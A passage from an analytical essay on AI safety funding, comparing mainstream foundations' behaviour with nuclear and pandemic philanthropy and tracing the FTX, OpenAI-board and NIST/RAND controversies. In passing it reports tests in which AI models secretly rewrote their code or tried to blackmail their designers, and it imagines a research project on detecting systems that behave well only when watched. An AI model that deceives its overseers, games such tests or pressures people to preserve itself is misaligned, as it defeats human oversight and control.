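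Part of this culture was a response to practical problems. The field had no degree courses, no credentials and almost no track records, so its funders had to back people without the usual signs of quality, which conventional foundations rely on heavily when they compare proposals. The field's funders paid for online courses, for training programmes whose leaders came from outside academia, and for web forums where researchers published without peer review. The lack of credentials and the informal institutions made the field look like a subculture and also made it hard for outsiders to assess, and a foundation that turned away might have been reacting to either. Campos and Schiff add that even the specialist funders struggled to hire grantmakers with enough technical skill.

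They warn that a movement with a few rich donors depends on those donors and is exposed to any trouble they bring, and they recommend a broader base of support. But they attribute the narrow base largely to how the field presented itself. Climate and animal campaigners described their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people a way to take part. AI safety researchers described theirs as a technical problem that most people could do nothing about, so no mass movement formed that might have brought in small donations. If they are right, some of the concentration would have occurred even if every mainstream foundation had been friendly to the field.

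### Foundations that did pay for research on AI

At least one established foundation also funded the field in these years. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that dates from 1925, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. This was one of the largest grants in the field's early history, and it went to people with well-known ties to the study of human extinction. The centre's first director, the philosopher Huw Price, had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI.

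The Trust had unusual freedom to fund the centre because it supports research in nearly every academic discipline, so an odd subject did not put an applicant outside its mission. The award came from an open competition for new centres that also produced one on forensic science. The new centre's agenda was wide too, and included present-day algorithms, autonomous weapons and the cultural history of thinking machines as well as superintelligence. The award is strong evidence that the subject was not off limits to mainstream funders. It is weaker evidence about the effect of effective altruism, because in December 2015 Open Philanthropy had only just begun to make grants for AI risk, and the subject was still only loosely associated with the movement.

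The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund followed in January 2017 with $27 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and local communities, gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, each gave $10 million, and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million. The main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which worked on topics such as fairness in automated decisions, the effect of algorithms on news, and software that advises judges.

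That is nearly what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in the same year, so donors were willing to spend money on AI. But only $6 million of it came from established foundations in the strict sense. Their choice of subject fits several explanations. Knight's concern with journalism led to algorithms and news, as mission mismatch predicts. The harms were already visible, which would suit a funder wary of speculation. A funder with an ideological objection to the safety camp would have chosen the same projects. The fund does rule out the simplest version of the expertise explanation, in which foundations didn't understand AI well enough to do anything about it, because they found two universities that did understand it and funded them. Hoffman had also been among OpenAI's first backers, so at least one donor saw no need to choose between the camps.

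The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019, is the best example for those who doubt that the link with effective altruism deterred mainstream funders. Anyone who looked into the centre could see that link. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million over five years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the grant was its largest AI recommendation of 2019, a year when its recommendations for all causes came to a little over $200 million. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had headed a research agency of the American intelligence services and, before that, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Helen Toner, another of the founding staff, came from Open Philanthropy.

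Hewlett still helped fund CSET, though it gave much less. It already had a programme on cybersecurity, and CSET studied the use of AI in cyberattack and defence, as well as computer chips, Chinese technology policy and the supply of skilled workers. Hewlett could therefore support CSET without taking any view on human extinction. Open Philanthropy had a quite different motive. Muehlhauser explains that it funded governance work that might help with transformative AI, whether or not the grantee cared about that kind of AI.

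Hewlett's support for CSET shows that a mainstream foundation would share a grantee with effective altruism's main funder when the work matched its own programme. This makes a strong fear of the association unlikely, at least at Hewlett before 2022, but it does not show that Hewlett would have funded research on loss of control over AI. A weaker version of the claim is still possible, because CSET was part of Georgetown, and a foundation might have been happy to fund work alongside effective altruists there but reluctant to do so at MIRI.

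### Fear of losing the main funder

Dependence on a few donors can also make people inside a field cautious. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk relied on what they called a techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being. Few people hold those views, and Cremer and Kemp objected to letting such a small group decide which risks to humanity count and what to do about them.

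In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum accompanying the paper, they wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing it, mostly because it might offend important funders. Others had warned that they or their institutions could lose funding. They urged organisations to rely less on effective altruist donors and technology billionaires.

By this account, the pressure came from colleagues who were guessing at what funders might do. Cremer and Kemp did not report a threat from a funder, and some of those who mentioned money may also have thought the paper was bad. But researchers can fear losing funding without being threatened. When one grantmaker pays for most of a field, a researcher who annoys it has few other sources of funding, so it is prudent to keep some disagreements private. An officer at another foundation who read the field's publications would then have found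 more agreement with the main funder's outlook than researchers felt, and might reasonably have concluded that the whole subject belonged to effective altruism.

In this way, concentrated funding could strengthen the field's identity even if no mainstream funder was deterred. The deterrence claim also requires that the field's identity made funding more concentrated, and the order of events between 2015 and 2021 can't show whether it did, because both grew over the same years and often through the same grants. Each payment to 80,000 Hours raised Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money and also brought more effective altruists into the field. A foundation that had never heard of the movement, and ignored AI risk because no expert had told it to care, would have left the same record as one that knew the movement well and avoided the field because of it.

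## Was it the subject? Speculative evidence and the comparison with nuclear and pandemic risk

A foundation officer who had never heard of effective altruism could still have doubted that AI catastrophe was a real danger, or that a grant would make it less likely. Better evidence about AI can resolve the first doubt, but it does much less to show that a particular grant helps. The second kind of doubt helped end the MacArthur Foundation's large programme on nuclear weapons, even though almost everyone agrees that those weapons are dangerous.

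### An imaginary grant review

Campos and Schiff report that foundations and government agencies increasingly ask for evaluation plans, cost-effectiveness analyses, randomised trials and logic models. A logic model traces the path from a funder's money to the activities it pays for, their immediate results, and the change the funder wants.

Suppose that in 2018 a university team with no link to effective altruism applies to a large foundation for $600,000 over two years. The team wants to build tests that reveal whether an AI system behaves well only while people are watching it. In the same month, an environmental group uses the same application form to ask for the same sum to clean up a river that farms are polluting.

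| What the form asks for | River project | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Plant trees along the banks | Design tests and run them on existing systems |
| Immediate results | Kilometres of bank planted | Papers, software, number of systems tested |
| Short-term outcome | Less fertiliser reaches the water | AI companies adopt the tests |
| Long-term outcome | Fish return | No AI catastrophe |
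| Starting point for comparison | Ten years of water samples | None |
| How to tell whether the grant worked | Compare with a similar river nearby | Unclear |

The programme officer has no trouble with the first three rows of the AI proposal. She sends it to two outside experts. A professor of machine learning replies that no existing system can deceive anyone, so the tests would have nothing to detect. A security specialist likes the idea but worries that companies would train their systems to pass the tests, which would hide the problem. The foundation's evaluation staff then ask what result would count as failure after two years. The team has no good answer, because 2020 will almost certainly pass without an AI catastrophe whether or not the tests work. The board funds the river proposal instead, and nobody has asked about the applicants' ties to effective altruism.

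Real foundations are more flexible than this. They fund basic science and policy research whose final benefits nobody can trace, and they could have judged the AI team on its papers and on whether companies used its tests. So the form doesn't force anyone to refuse, and an officer who disliked the field for other reasons could use it as an excuse. But it makes refusal easy, and would have done so for applicants of any background.

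The field's own funders have the same trouble. Extinction could happen only once, so nobody can learn from earlier cases, and if it never happens, nobody can say which grant prevented it. Campos and Schiff explain that specialist grantmakers rely on indirect indicators, which depend on contested views about how AI will develop. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm. Specialists also try to estimate what would have happened without a grant. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, funding an eleventh may add very little, even if its research is excellent.

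People who had spent years on the subject could not agree whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had made the world safer, so a new funder could reasonably have stayed out of the field. Yet the specialists kept giving. A funder's tolerance for uncertainty therefore matters as much as the uncertainty itself, and conventional foundations have sometimes tolerated a great deal of it.

### Decades of paying for a war not to happen

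The MacArthur Foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Carnegie Corporation of New York, also a foundation, has given more than $160 million since 1983, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025).

Much of what these grants were meant to achieve is invisible. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, whose work MacArthur supported, complained in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people measure success by what happens, although what doesn't happen is just as important in his field. James McKeon, a Carnegie programme officer, told Axios that one could call it "a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used", but that Carnegie wanted to be more specific (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke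 risks*, 2025).

Two of America's best-known foundations spent decades trying to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, even though they could not prove that they had prevented one. The difficulty of proving success therefore does not alone explain why conventional foundations would avoid AI risk research.

Nuclear funders could measure progress toward their final goal. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits arms control agreements and other treaties since the Reagan administration with cutting the number of warheads from over 70,000 to under 15,000. Funders could also count treaties and countries with nuclear weapons. Nobody had to argue that the weapons could work, because they had destroyed two cities in 1945. A funder approached about AI in 2010 had no such event as evidence and hardly any measures of progress.

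MacArthur and Carnegie were already funding nuclear work when the Singularity Institute relied on donations from a few technology investors. So conventional foundations treated nuclear and AI risk differently before effective altruism had a name.

### Why MacArthur left

In December 2015 MacArthur's board endorsed a "Big Bet" on nuclear risk. It aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Under the foundation's explicit logic model, policy ideas and talks between countries would help stabilise the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, which would make a global agreement on the materials possible by 2030.

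MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to check the programme's progress. By June 2020 the programme had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) reports that the early steps had gone fairly well. Grantees had produced credible proposals, kept channels open between hostile governments and contributed to some concrete decisions, such as closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The United States had abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms control treaties, and private groups had little influence over the president who made those choices.

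Two of the four measures of stability, the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons, had not got worse, but ORS Impact found it hard to connect that result to MacArthur's grants. It saw no clear "line of sight" from the work to a stable system by 2025 unless both the political situation and the foundation's strategy changed.

The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grantmaking, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, and announced the decision in 2021. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, programme staff Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater gave the same reason as the evaluators, that they could not see how to reach the goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. The foundation set aside about $30 million for a final round of grants, with the last payments due at the end of 2023.

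MacArthur's stated reason closely matches the difficulty with the imaginary AI proposal. The foundation could see what its grantees produced and who listened to them, but could not connect this to the outcome it wanted. It reached that verdict even though it fully accepted the danger and the field had decades of experience and many recognised experts. A foundation that applied the same standard to AI safety in 2020 would have found a weaker chain of evidence, whether or not the applicants were associated with effective altruism.

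Some of MacArthur's grantees doubted that the stated reason was the only one. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the association's director called it puzzling that the board hadn't moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. Krepon blamed fashion and a change of leadership. He pointed out that MacArthur was about to make a large bet on ending homelessness, another problem that would certainly persist.

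The programme's design also contributed to the exit. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, all four Big Bets were due to end, including the one on climate. The exit is therefore weaker evidence about measurement, since emissions are far easier to count than averted wars. Still, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) notes that the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned because of the review.

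MacArthur published its evaluation and explained its decision, which is more than foundations usually do, but its own grantees were still guessing at its motives. Outsiders have far less information about funders' motives on AI risk.

### How much money went, and who came in

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates the gap using data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations in the field where Alexandra Toma had worked. It estimates that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or just under a third. MacArthur's share may have been somewhat larger, since the grants that ORS Impact counted average about $17.5 million a year, and Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the figure at around $20 million.

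The total afterwards is less certain. Toma expected it to settle at about $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and is close to effective altruism, planned to give about $10 million a year. *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024) reported a steeper fall, from $50 million to $30 million.

The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reproduces yearly figures from the funders' database, which vary even more. They fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Most of that decline came before MacArthur stopped paying, so its exit can't be the only cause. Some of the variation may come from funders recording a grant for several years' work in the year they approve it, but the decline itself is not in dispute. By 2024, nearly half of the ten core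 organisations that MacArthur supported in its final round had found some replacement money, and most were worried about the future.

Some of the new money came from donors close to effective altruism, so their share of nuclear philanthropy rose as MacArthur, the largest conventional funder, withdrew for its own reasons. The dates show that effective altruists did not drive MacArthur away, though someone who first looked at the field in 2025 could easily have assumed that they had put other foundations off. Nobody has comparable records of decisions about AI, where the same sequence could have produced much of the pattern that the deterrence claim is meant to explain.

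The conventional funders who stayed in the nuclear field were not put off by the newcomers either. In June 2022 Toma was highly confident that they would welcome new donors "with open arms", as they had welcomed Longview. She even quoted Sam Bankman-Fried with approval on the value of political spending. But she had reasons to be encouraging, because she was writing to attract new donors, and a fund run by Founders Pledge, an effective altruist charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, had paid for part of her report.

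Carnegie's actions three years later are better evidence. In April 2025 it launched a consortium to fund nuclear work, contributing up to $4 million of a total of up to $10.2 million. Longview and Founders Pledge joined publicly as partners. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) lists 12 grants worth $5.44 million, chosen from nearly 500 applications. Carnegie funded eight of the 12, seven of them jointly with Longview or Founders Pledge.

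Carnegie would hardly have funded grant after grant alongside Longview and Founders Pledge if it had feared being associated with effective altruism. But it had been in the nuclear field for four decades and was short of partners after MacArthur left. Longview and Founders Pledge were also joining a field that conventional foundations had built. In AI safety, a conventional foundation would be the newcomer to a field that effective altruists had largely paid for, and it might worry more about the association.

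Nuclear policy also differs from AI in ways unrelated to evidence. Governments had run nuclear arsenals for decades before most of these grants, so there were officials to advise, treaties to defend and university departments that studied both. MacArthur already had a programme on international peace and security that nuclear work fitted. Conventional funders' long record of supporting nuclear work therefore supports the mission-mismatch explanation about as well as the speculative-evidence one.

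### Pandemics: a catastrophe that arrived

Pandemic preparedness is closer to AI in one respect, because effective altruist donors were prominent in it before most people took the danger seriously. But the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a conventional American funder of science, supported the field before they did, through a biosecurity programme that ran for roughly the first decade of the century. In 2017 the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust joined several governments in launching the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against diseases likely to cause epidemics and started with $460 million.

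In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies severe outbreaks, including deliberate ones. By May 2021, Open Philanthropy had also given over $20 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to EA Forum's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*. The initiative works on biological threats as well as nuclear ones.

Mainstream and effective altruist funders have cooperated on pandemic risk. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation ran a simulation of a coronavirus pandemic, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. The Gates Foundation evidently did not mind sharing a project on global catastrophe with effective altruism's largest funder. Anyone who claims that the link with effective altruism kept foundations away from AI risk would have to explain why it did not keep them away from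 this exercise.

One possible answer is that mainstream foundations and effective altruists mostly funded different things. Gates and Wellcome concentrated on existing natural diseases, which suited their health missions, and vaccine programmes could report trial results and doses given. Work on engineered diseases that might kill far more people than any natural outbreak depended much more on Open Philanthropy. AI funding was similarly divided, with established foundations paying for research on harms that people could already document and effective altruists paying for research on harms that nobody had yet seen. Because the division appears in both fields, the type of evidence explains it better than anything specific to AI safety's reputation. However, effective altruists were prominent in the more speculative work in both fields, so the comparison cannot rule out their influence.

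COVID-19 might have served as a test, because a catastrophe that people had warned about had just happened. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022, and the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Rockefeller Foundation also contributed. But COVID-19 was not an engineered pandemic, and nobody seems to publish yearly totals for philanthropic work on worst-case pandemics, so it is hard to tell whether conventional foundations began funding that work. Donors close to effective altruism stayed in the field. Founders Pledge reports that its members granted $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023, and that it identified three new funding opportunities in biosecurity.

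Even a demonstrated danger may hold donors' attention only briefly. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle 2025) borrows the term "panic-neglect" cycle from pandemic specialists for the habit of rushing to respond to a disaster and then losing interest. Persbo and Seyle think people naturally overrate threats they can easily remember and underrate slow ones. On that view, without a memorable incident, AI risk was at a disadvantage with donors no matter who promoted it.

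### Climate and the size of the gap

Coefficient Giving estimates that climate receives about twenty times as much philanthropic money as AI safety and security, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. That is about ten to sixteen times Toma's estimate of $47 million for nuclear issues. The two estimates come from different years and probably differ in what they count, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

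By 2024, AI safety was well funded compared with nuclear security, but it depended on a narrow range of donors. The field looks underfunded when compared with climate.

Climate also shows how measurement helps a cause. A climate funder can usually say which way an indicator should move, even if it can't prove that its grant caused the change. AI safety funders often can't say even that, because of the sign uncertainty Muehlhauser described.

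### Does better evidence since 2023 change the picture?

It has become much harder to dismiss AI risk as mere speculation. Campos and Schiff describe how expert opinion shifted publicly during 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, left Google, citing concerns about the technology. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A funder who consulted experts that year would have heard views very different from those in the sceptical panel report of 2009.

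In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that evidence increasingly supported arguments that had been theoretical. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's own "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse. In artificial tests, other models had secretly rewritten their code or tried to blackmail their designers. In one survey, biologists and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Some models reached part of that standard within months.

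Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it chose striking examples. The evidence on biological misuse concerns a danger that health and security funders already recognise. A model's attempt at blackmail in a contrived test shows that such behaviour is possible, but the claim that it could lead to permanent loss of human control still rests largely on argument.

The middle rows of the grant form have also become easier to fill in. Developers and government institutes now use standard tests of AI systems' hacking and biology abilities before release, and an applicant can count those uses. Coefficient Giving's grants helped create two such tests, Cybench and LAB-Bench. In 2018 the imaginary team could only have said that somebody might adopt its tests.

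The problem in the last row has hardly changed. A funder still can't observe an averted catastrophe, or be sure that helping a company with safety doesn't also speed up its AI development. MacArthur left the nuclear field over this kind of problem, so a foundation can be fully persuaded of the danger and still decide it has no useful grant to make. Slow growth in mainstream funding after 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that the link with effective altruism deterred funders.

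Stronger evidence would come from a foundation that accepts that the danger is real and already funds work whose success can't be observed, yet still avoids research on AI catastrophe. Carnegie funds work of that kind, but it has not avoided AI altogether. Its consortium invites proposals on how artificial intelligence changes the risk of nuclear war, a question that lets a conventional funder support research on an AI catastrophe without leaving its usual field.

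## 2022 to 2025: scandal, press scrutiny and political hostility

For most of 2022, effective altruism had more money and friendlier press than ever. By the spring of 2024, a judge had sentenced its most generous new donor to 25 years in prison, Politico had run a series of articles on its influence in Washington, and much of Silicon Valley blamed it for the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. If a bad reputation could keep foundations from funding research on catastrophic AI risk, the effect should have appeared in these years.

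### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, with AI as one of its main funding areas. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it and MacAskill advised it, so the connection with effective altruism was obvious. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

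The staff resigned together on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sought to recover money that charities had already received. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million.

These repayments gave cautious foundations a reason to keep their distance that had little to do with image. A charity that owes money to a bankrupt donor's creditors may have to cut a project that another donor is funding. A grant officer checking an applicant's accounts in early 2023 would have wanted to know how much of the money came from FTX. Outsiders could not have distinguished a refusal on that ground from a refusal to be associated with effective altruists.

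The collapse also left researchers without money for approved projects. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply to it for funding. No conventional foundation seems to have made a similar offer, but few could have moved that fast in any field.

### Most of the public never noticed

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, has surveyed Americans about effective altruism since before FTX failed. Asking people whether they have heard of it badly overstates awareness. In 2025, 8% of respondents claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words and applied two checks to the answers. The looser check accepted a vague but roughly correct explanation, while the strict one required an explanation that clearly showed the person had come across the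 movement.

| When | Sample | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed the looser check | Passed the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | – | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* gives the 2022 estimates. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* gives those for 2023 and disputes a YouGov poll of 1,000 people that had put familiarity at 22%. The apparent fall after 2022 may only reflect changes in how the researchers judged the answers, but the figures make it very unlikely that FTX made effective altruism a household name.

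Most people who knew of effective altruism liked it. *Pulse 2024* reports that 51% of the people who passed the strict check had a positive view and 38% a negative one. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 65% to 70% had a positive view and 20% to 28% a negative one, depending on the check. The improvement is probably noise, since so few respondents knew the movement (1% of 5,600 people is only 56).

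The scandal at FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, seems to have lowered opinion of effective altruism among the few people who had heard of both. Among people who passed the strict check in 2025, those who knew of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, while the others gave it 5.6. The scandal may have caused the difference, but people who knew of FTX probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

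Even among the movement's own members, satisfaction with the community fell only slightly after FTX collapsed. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) puts the average at 6.99 out of 10 just after the collapse and 6.77 a year later.

However, the opinions of foundation officers matter most here, because they award the grants. In 2022, people with graduate degrees were about three times as likely to pass the looser check as people who had finished only high school (11.7% against 3.7%), and students at highly ranked universities also did better than average. Foundation officers tend to have such backgrounds, and those who work on technology read the publications that covered the scandal. A large share of officers probably knew about it, but nobody seems to have surveyed them.

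The limited evidence about wealthy individuals doesn't suggest that they withdrew. *Misanthropic Altruism*, an article in Pirate Wires, a publication hostile to effective altruism, claims that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, also in Pirate Wires, predicts that people who have grown rich from AI companies will favour the movement's causes over the arts and universities that rich donors traditionally support. But these donors come from the same industry and often the same social circles as the movement, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the Ford or MacArthur foundations would react.

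### Critics whom foundations already knew

At the end of November 2022, weeks after FTX failed, WIRED published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. Gebru argued that the movement's influence on AI research was feeding a race to build harmful systems. On this view, a grant for AI safety could do damage, which is a much more serious charge than wasting money.

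Gebru's research institute had opened a year earlier with money from Ford, MacArthur and other conventional foundations. Ford and MacArthur, whose absence from AI safety needs explaining, therefore had a grantee who thought the field dangerous. Their programme officers didn't have to agree with her, but they were likely to hear her view of AI safety before anyone else's.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a milder case in the journal *Science*. They argued that technical fixes alone could not make AI safe, because much of the danger depends on the people and institutions that use it. They also called the field a "near-monoculture", a phrase Campos and Schiff quote. Foundation presidents would listen to Nelson, who had run the White House's science office under President Biden and, before that, the Social Science Research Council, which works closely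 with foundations.

Lazar and Nelson wanted to widen AI safety. A foundation they persuaded would have had a reason to pay for social scientists to study the dangers of advanced AI, and no reason to ignore those dangers. If their article influenced funders, it probably affected which safety work they funded more than whether they funded any.

Neither criticism depended on anything Bankman-Fried had done, though the scandal may have made the critics easier to believe. Critics on the ethics side were making similar arguments before the collapse and still making them in 2025, when AlgorithmWatch warned that a focus on humanity's survival can look neutral while drawing attention away from immediate harms that are harder to count.

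### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Toner had gone from Open Philanthropy to CSET. Many commentators and investors treated the dismissal as the movement's attempt to slow AI down. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

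Toner later said that the directors dismissed Altman because he had withheld information from them and misled them. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI commissioned to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. OpenAI had reasons to want an uncontroversial explanation. Still, neither Toner nor the company attributed the dismissal to effective altruism, though they disagreed about a great deal.

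The popular version affected the movement's reputation more than the accurate one. Ten months later, a Republican senator was still citing McCauley's departure from the board in a letter about a different organisation. But the people most offended were technology executives and investors. A foundation that distrusted technology companies might even have thought better of directors who tried to control one, so it is hard to say whether the episode would have attracted such a foundation or put it off.

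### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Within days of the Politico story, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

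Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. In remarks that appear in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he said its founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

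That December Politico ran a long feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which critics called the movement a cult and dwelt on its members' group houses and love lives. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, made a more substantial criticism. She said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's support, and that none of the money was for risks to human survival. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that experts disagreed about AI risk and that he did not want to hide this. He added that people had once dismissed the organisation's pandemic work as speculative too.

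Several researchers who criticised the movement in the feature would speak only anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism, the same fear that Cremer and Kemp had described two years earlier. The claim that the link deterred mainstream funders would be better supported if researchers had worried that a grant from Open Philanthropy would lose them their grant from another funder, but none in the feature mentioned that worry.

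### The letter about RAND

The closest thing to a documented dispute over a mainstream grant began on 14 December 2023, when six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up a US AI Safety Institute. They had learned that NIST planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research.

Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that one of the groups was the RAND Corporation. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and its staff had helped the White House with Biden's executive order on AI. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership, and NIST would not confirm one.

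Most of the on-record evidence about the lawmakers' objections concerns procedure. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, said NIST officials had told the committee's staff on 2 November that they meant to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. The officials then left the plan out of a public session on 17 November and a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) treated the dispute as one about transparency.

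The lawmakers also attacked the quality of the research. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) quotes their complaint that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They thought good tests of AI systems could take years to develop, and they wanted NIST to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal science money. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as work that lacked academic peer review. RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick responded that the committee had misrepresented the think tank, according to an updated version of the Politico story.

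The claim that affiliation mattered comes from two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. Both told Politico that RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk worried the committee. Neither seems to have worked for the committee, and a technology company has its own interest in who writes the tests for its products. The policy specialist also explained the worry partly in terms of quality, saying that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks and that the committee cared about measurement.

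The letter is decent evidence that lawmakers doubted the research and disliked the procedure, but weak evidence that they objected to effective altruism itself. These objections are partly connected, though. When one funder pays for much of a small field, the researchers tend to know and cite one another, and a sceptical outsider will find their work self-referential. An official could reject such work purely on quality, and the concentration of funding would still be partly to blame.

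If Politico's sources were right, NIST, a national science agency, wanted to give RAND money for AI safety research in the same year as the grants from Open Philanthropy, and Congress got in the way. NIST responded that it was looking at ways to hold a competition and hadn't decided anything. It didn't say that Open Philanthropy's involvement would count against an applicant.

The US government kept working with people close to effective altruism. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new institute, after press reports that some NIST staff objected to his links with the movement. The institute also admitted GovAI, which had taken money through the Centre for Effective Altruism, to its consortium of outside organisations. An agency determined to avoid the association would not have made these decisions, although neither was a grant.

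### Cruz and Sacks

The letter to NIST had bipartisan support. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a more hostile approach to RAND. On 13 September 2024, he wrote to Matheny that the Biden administration was using AI safety as a pretext to control speech (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He demanded an account of RAND's part in the executive order, the names of staff who had worked on it or been paid by outside organisations, and a list of federal grants related to misinformation or AI. RAND had already said that it gave only initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions.

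The letter mentions effective altruism once, in a description of McCauley, who also worked at RAND. Open Philanthropy features more prominently, but Cruz wrongly called it "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz mainly argued that big companies wanted regulation to protect themselves and that Democrats wanted it to censor people.

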